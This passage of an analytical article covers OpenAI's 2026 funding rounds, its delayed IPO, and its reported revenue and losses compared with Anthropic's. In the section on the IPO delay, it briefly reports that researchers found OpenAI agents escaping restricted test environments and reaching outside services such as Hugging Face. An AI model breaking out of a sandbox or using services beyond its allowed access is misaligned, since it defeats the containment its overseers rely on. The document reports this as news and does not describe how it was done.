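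The round closed at $122 billion, for a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The price per share probably did not change during the fundraising, although press reports gave valuations of $830 billion, $840 billion and $852 billion. Subtracting the amount OpenAI was expected to raise at each point ($100 billion, $110 billion and $122 billion) gives a pre-money valuation of $730 billion every time. The new investors bought about 14% of the company. If OpenAI issued no other shares, that reduced the foundation's stake from 26% to about 22%, not counting any shares from the foundation's warrant.

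### The filing and the decision to wait

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a US IPO. A confidential filing lets regulators review a company's draft documents before the public can see them, so OpenAI did not yet have to publish its accounts. The filing came slightly before the second half of 2026, the earliest date Wang and colleagues' sources had mentioned. OpenAI said a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. But according to TechSpot, Reuters reported that the shares could begin trading as early as September, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

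Anthropic had announced its own confidential filing on 1 June, soon after raising money at a valuation of about $965 billion. Michael Ashley Schulman of the investment firm Cerity Partners told Reuters that OpenAI was "keeping options open" as its rival moved ahead. If he is right, the filing was partly a precaution and did not commit OpenAI to a date.

Altman then reportedly told employees to expect a listing "within the next year" (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'*). Two weeks later the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. A main consideration was the IPO of Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then fallen sharply (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Altman was reportedly also holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*).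 In August Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. By then Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI on revenue and OpenAI's losses were widening (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

On 11 September Altman ruled out listing shares in 2026 in an interview with Fortune. He said "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" because of what was happening with AI safety. He said OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and on how companies and governments could cooperate. OpenAI had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels of capability, he added, and it had to be free to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

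There had been serious incidents that summer. Curry (2026) noted in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* that researchers had reported OpenAI agents escaping restricted test environments and getting into outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. An Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI had just resigned, accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. Altman's argument about shareholders is also reasonable. Private investors want a return too, but they can't sell their shares on a bad day, and OpenAI does not have to explain a pause to the stock market every quarter.

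The timing counts against treating safety as the main reason. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, pointed out that the 2027 date was months old and had already been explained in two other ways, by the valuation and by whether the company was ready. She added that this did not make the safety explanation untrue. The date went back at least to October 2025, almost a year before Altman's interview, when Wang and colleagues reported that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had a 2027 target. Altman's decision therefore kept OpenAI on the schedule Friar had already described.

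Valuation alone does not explain the decision either. Days after the interview, the Financial Times reported that investors had approached OpenAI about a private round at about $1.2 trillion, above the $1 trillion that Altman had reportedly wanted. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). One person told Bloomberg that the extra money could let OpenAI postpone its listing by one or two quarters. In 2025 Altman had expected OpenAI to go public because it needed capital. If private investors could provide that capital, OpenAI could wait.

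Curry noted that delaying a listing also delays the financial and governance disclosures that come with it. When a company stays private for the sake of safety, the public has less information about how it is run, including how it balances safety against revenue. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at a conference in early November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

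### The November 2026 round and the record of valuations

Investors did not accept the valuation OpenAI originally sought. On 6 November a source said the company had closed the first $11 billion of a new round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Two investors said OpenAI had first sought up to $30 billion at $1.5 trillion, and that SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX had taken part in the round. Bloomberg reported the round first, but Reuters had its own sources. Enthusiasm for AI companies had cooled over the previous month, and some investors had cut their estimate of Anthropic's value at its planned IPO from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. By 12 November CNBC had reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion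 Valuation* (2026).

| Date | Valuation | What set the price | New money for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $20 billion | Secondary share sale | None |
| Early 2023 | $27 billion to $29 billion | Round that probably includes Microsoft's investment | More than $10.3 billion |
| Late 2023 | $86 billion | Secondary share sale | None |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | Round led by Thrive Capital | $6.6 billion |
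| March 2025 | $300 billion | Round led by SoftBank | $40 billion, in tranches |
| Autumn 2025 | $500 billion | Secondary share sale | None |
| Early 2026 | $852 billion | Round with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank | $122 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | First part of a round with SoftBank and MGX | $15 billion by 12 November |

The figures for October 2024, March 2025 and early 2026 are post-money, so part of each increase is cash that investors had just put in. OpenAI's valuation rose by about $1.1 trillion between the October 2024 round and November 2026, while investors agreed to put in roughly $177 billion. Mixing pre-money and post-money valuations can exaggerate a rise. In September 2026, for example, Dina wrote that a round at a $1.5 trillion valuation would roughly double the last private valuation, using the pre-money figure of $730 billion. The increase from the post-money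 figure of $852 billion would have been 76%. Investors accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 47% above the $852 billion figure.

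## Reported revenue and losses against later accounts

A valuation of $1.25 trillion makes sense only if OpenAI's revenue keeps growing and eventually exceeds its costs. Outsiders first saw reliable figures for both in June 2026, when the blogger Zitron published numbers from the company's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron sells newsletters that are critical of AI companies, but the Financial Times independently verified the documents. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the documents.

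### Forecasts and results

| Item | Forecast | Date of forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 revenue | $1 billion | December 2022 | $3.7 billion |
| 2024 revenue | $3.7 billion | September 2024 | $3.7 billion |
| 2024 loss | Up to $5 billion | September 2024 | Operating loss of $8.78 billion; net loss of $5.09 billion after other holders' share |
| 2025 revenue | $11.6 billion | September 2024 | $13.07 billion |
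| Annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $20 billion | Late 2025 | About $24 billion |

Hu's stories carried both sets of forecasts, though the New York Times published the September 2024 figures first, from documents OpenAI had shown to potential investors. *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) reports that CNBC separately confirmed the annual forecasts.

OpenAI made its first forecast for 2024 when ChatGPT was about two weeks old, and actual revenue was 3.7 times as high. The company expected $200 million in 2023, but ChatGPT alone brought in $700 million that year, according to Hu and Cai. The second forecast for 2024 was much easier to get right because almost nine months of the year had passed, and August's revenue of $300 million already worked out at $3.6 billion a year. The forecast for 2025 is a better test because it required revenue to triple, and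 actual revenue was about 13% above the forecast.

The $24 billion in the last row is an annualized figure, based on monthly revenue of $2 billion by the end of 2025. The monthly figure comes from *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵), a Chinese account of the Financial Times' reporting, and it fits the other evidence. The Information reported revenue of about $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025, which leaves about $8.8 billion for the second half. OpenAI was taking in about $1 billion a month in July, according to *OpenAI hits $12 bln in annualized revenue, sees higher costs* (2025), and a steady rise to $2 billion in December would add up to $9 billion. The $2 billion may be slightly rounded up, since revenue averaged $1.9 billion a month in the first quarter of 2026, but even that is nearly $23 billion annualized. OpenAI's actual revenue for 2025 was a little over half as much.

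### Why one year has several losses

The forecast loss of $5 billion for 2024 and the audited $5.09 billion measure different things. The forecast left out share-based pay, as Ma noted. The accounts show an operating loss of $8.78 billion and a net loss of $8.84 billion. They assign $3.74 billion of the net loss to "noncontrolling" holders, meaning other owners of stakes in businesses that a company controls, leaving $5.09 billion. Zitron could not explain how OpenAI calculated that deduction. Nobody outside the company can tell how accurate the forecast was without knowing the cost of the share awards.

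The differences are much larger for 2025. The accounts get from revenue to the widely quoted loss of $38.5 billion in three steps:

1. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, so its operating loss was $20.92 billion.
2. OpenAI recorded a loss of $41.55 billion as investors' convertible interests and warrants rose in value, the non-cash charge that came with its old structure. After interest and other small items, the net loss was $60.35 billion.
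3. The accounts assign $21.82 billion of that to other holders, leaving $38.53 billion for OpenAI itself.

The Financial Times also reported a loss of around $8 billion. That figure excludes stock pay, computing that OpenAI paid for with Microsoft credits, and the change in the value of investors' interests, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026). Getting from the operating loss to $8 billion requires removing about $13 billion of costs.

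The operating loss best shows what the business costs to run. The $38.5 billion figure overstates that cost because it mostly reflects investors' enthusiasm for OpenAI, and the charge behind it should not recur now that the company has restructured. The $8 billion figure understates the cost because it leaves out shares given to employees and computing paid for with Microsoft's credits. Without the shares, employees would want more cash, and issuing them leaves existing shareholders owning less of the company. OpenAI used the computing and will have to buy it with cash when the credits run out.

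Zitron's headline about losses growing nearly eightfold compares $38.53 billion with $5.09 billion, so it includes the effect of the revaluation. The operating loss grew about 2.4-fold while revenue grew 3.5-fold, so the operating loss fell from 237% of revenue in 2024 to 160% in 2025.

Cash burn, the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash it takes in, is a separate measure and the best guide to when OpenAI will need more money. The Information reported that OpenAI burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025. Asianet Newsable described the same $2.5 billion as a loss, which cannot be right, because research and development alone cost $6.7 billion in those months, $2.4 billion more than revenue, and OpenAI also had to pay to serve its customers.

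Confusing these measures can also make a forecast look worse than it was. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, reports that documents OpenAI gave investors in the summer of 2025 forecast about $22 billion in spending and a $9 billion net loss for the year. Audited costs were $12 billion higher than the forecast spending. But an adjusted loss of $8 billion on revenue of $13 billion implies spending of about $21 billion, close to the forecast. The documents probably left out much the same items as the Financial Times did.

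### Where the money goes

Research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025, or 56% of the total. It includes training, in which a company runs large amounts of data through a model to set its internal values. The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people later use it. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development, and Zitron believes most of that went on training.

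OpenAI's costs rise with use, including use by people who pay nothing, because every answer takes computing power. Most software companies can add a customer for almost nothing. OpenAI's cost of revenue, mainly the cost of delivering its service, rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025. Microsoft received $6.05 billion of the 2025 amount. In all, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion that year, about half of OpenAI's total costs.

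If the payments for research and for cost of revenue were both mainly for computing, about 36% of OpenAI's computing at Microsoft went to serving users. Epoch AI, a research group, had assumed 40% in its estimate of OpenAI's costs.

OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue, rose from about 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. It then fell to 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Gross profit that quarter was $2.2 billion, while research and development cost $8.6 billion.

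OpenAI has also committed to buying computing power years ahead. Smith reported commitments of up to $1.4 trillion over eight years, and 张 put the purchases that OpenAI cannot cancel at about $665 billion up to 2030. In July 2026 OpenAI raised its computing budget for the period to $750 billion, according to a headline carried by 每经网's *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (2026). Under these contracts, OpenAI must pay even if it uses less computing power than it expected. Disappointing sales could therefore hurt its suppliers too. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, warned that shares in Nvidia and Oracle could fall sharply if OpenAI failed to meet its obligations.

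### Losses in 2026 and competition with Anthropic

In August 2026, Berber Jin and Corrie Driebusch of the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's second-quarter results, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* noted. Revenue grew 18% from the first quarter, to $6.7 billion. Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion* reported an operating loss of $12.3 billion, up from $9.3 billion. OpenAI lost about $1.84 for each dollar of revenue, a worse ratio than in 2025.

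Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $11.6 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was $4.73 billion, about $1 billion less than OpenAI's. Some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed that the company had not made more progress against Anthropic.

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported, helped by demand for its newer models and business products. The Wall Street Journal saw documents that put the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The adjusted loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter, so it grew more slowly than revenue. The $10.9 billion is not directly comparable with the $12.3 billion from August because it leaves out stock pay, which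 came to $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With stock pay included, the third-quarter loss was about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for each dollar of revenue.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. But excluding some costs, it reported an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which implies an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion.

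OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer.

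This difference explains only part of Anthropic's lead. In September 2026, when OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion under its own method, it told investors the figure would be an estimated $70 billion under Anthropic's. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by the same 40% would give $14 billion, still about $3 billion less than Anthropic's.

### How the need for revenue changed OpenAI's products

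Advertising is the clearest change. Altman had called ads in ChatGPT "unsettling" and a "last resort", but OpenAI introduced them in February 2026, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. By August they were bringing in money at an annual rate of $1 billion, about 2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. That is a modest return so far for reversing its position, but advertising is one of the few ways OpenAI can earn anything from the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying.

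OpenAI has not carried out the price rises it planned in 2024. It told investors that a ChatGPT subscription would go from $20 a month to $22 by the end of that year and to $44 within five years. The standard Plus subscription still cost $20 in August 2026, as 张 pointed out. OpenAI had instead added an $8 plan and others at $100 to $200. In July 2026 it cut the prices of two models, GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Competition for customers seems to have limited what OpenAI could charge.

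OpenAI has also moved towards selling to businesses. Consumer subscriptions provided about 60% of revenue in early 2026, but in November Greg Brockman said that business sales had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of revenue. Wheatley linked the departure of several senior executives to a shift towards AI agents that automate office work. OpenAI was partly following Anthropic, which had already succeeded in this market with its coding tool. OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, about five times as much as in 2024.

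### The case for spending now

OpenAI argues that it is losing money by choice. Friar, the finance chief, said in November 2025 that the company had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to. Altman wrote that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk than having too much. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that demand for AI already exceeded the supply of computing power. On this view, revenue from better models will eventually pay for the research.

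The 2025 accounts support part of this argument. OpenAI kept about $5.6 billion after the cost of revenue, so it did not lose money on the average sale. But marketing and administration cost $7.3 billion, so even without research OpenAI would have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion. To break even, it would also have had to cut those costs or leave stock pay out of the calculation. A company that stopped research would also soon be selling older models than its rivals, so research is partly a cost of keeping its present customers.

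Growth could still close the gap. At its 2025 gross margin, OpenAI would have needed about $62 billion in revenue to cover that year's research, marketing and administration. Its annualized revenue in September 2026 was not far below that. But its costs had grown too, and research spending was running at more than $34 billion a year in the first quarter of 2026, up from $19 billion in 2025. The plan works only if research spending eventually grows more slowly than sales, and competition with Anthropic makes it harder to slow that spending.

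### Whether to trust figures from a pitch

OpenAI was seeking money when it made the forecasts that Hu and her colleagues reported, but its revenue forecasts for a year or two ahead were too low. Sales exceeded the December 2022 forecast by a wide margin and the forecast for 2025 by a smaller one, even though OpenAI never made the price rises that it had told investors would bring in part of its future revenue. A company that goes back to investors almost every year has a reason to forecast cautiously, because missing one forecast makes the next round harder.

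The $70 billion figure from September 2026 is a stronger example of promotion. The Financial Times was first to report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was actually close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Sources told Mills of Axios that investors had wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's. That is a fair reason to calculate the $70 billion figure, but news outlets, including Axios, reported it without that explanation. Loss forecasts also need care, because they have tended to leave out stock pay and other real costs.

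OpenAI's longer forecasts are still untested. In 2024 it expected $100 billion of revenue in 2029. In the documents from the summer of 2025, it moved that date up by about a year and added a target of about $200 billion for 2030, when it expected to be profitable. It also forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028. Its operating losses were about $35 billion in the first three quarters of 2026.
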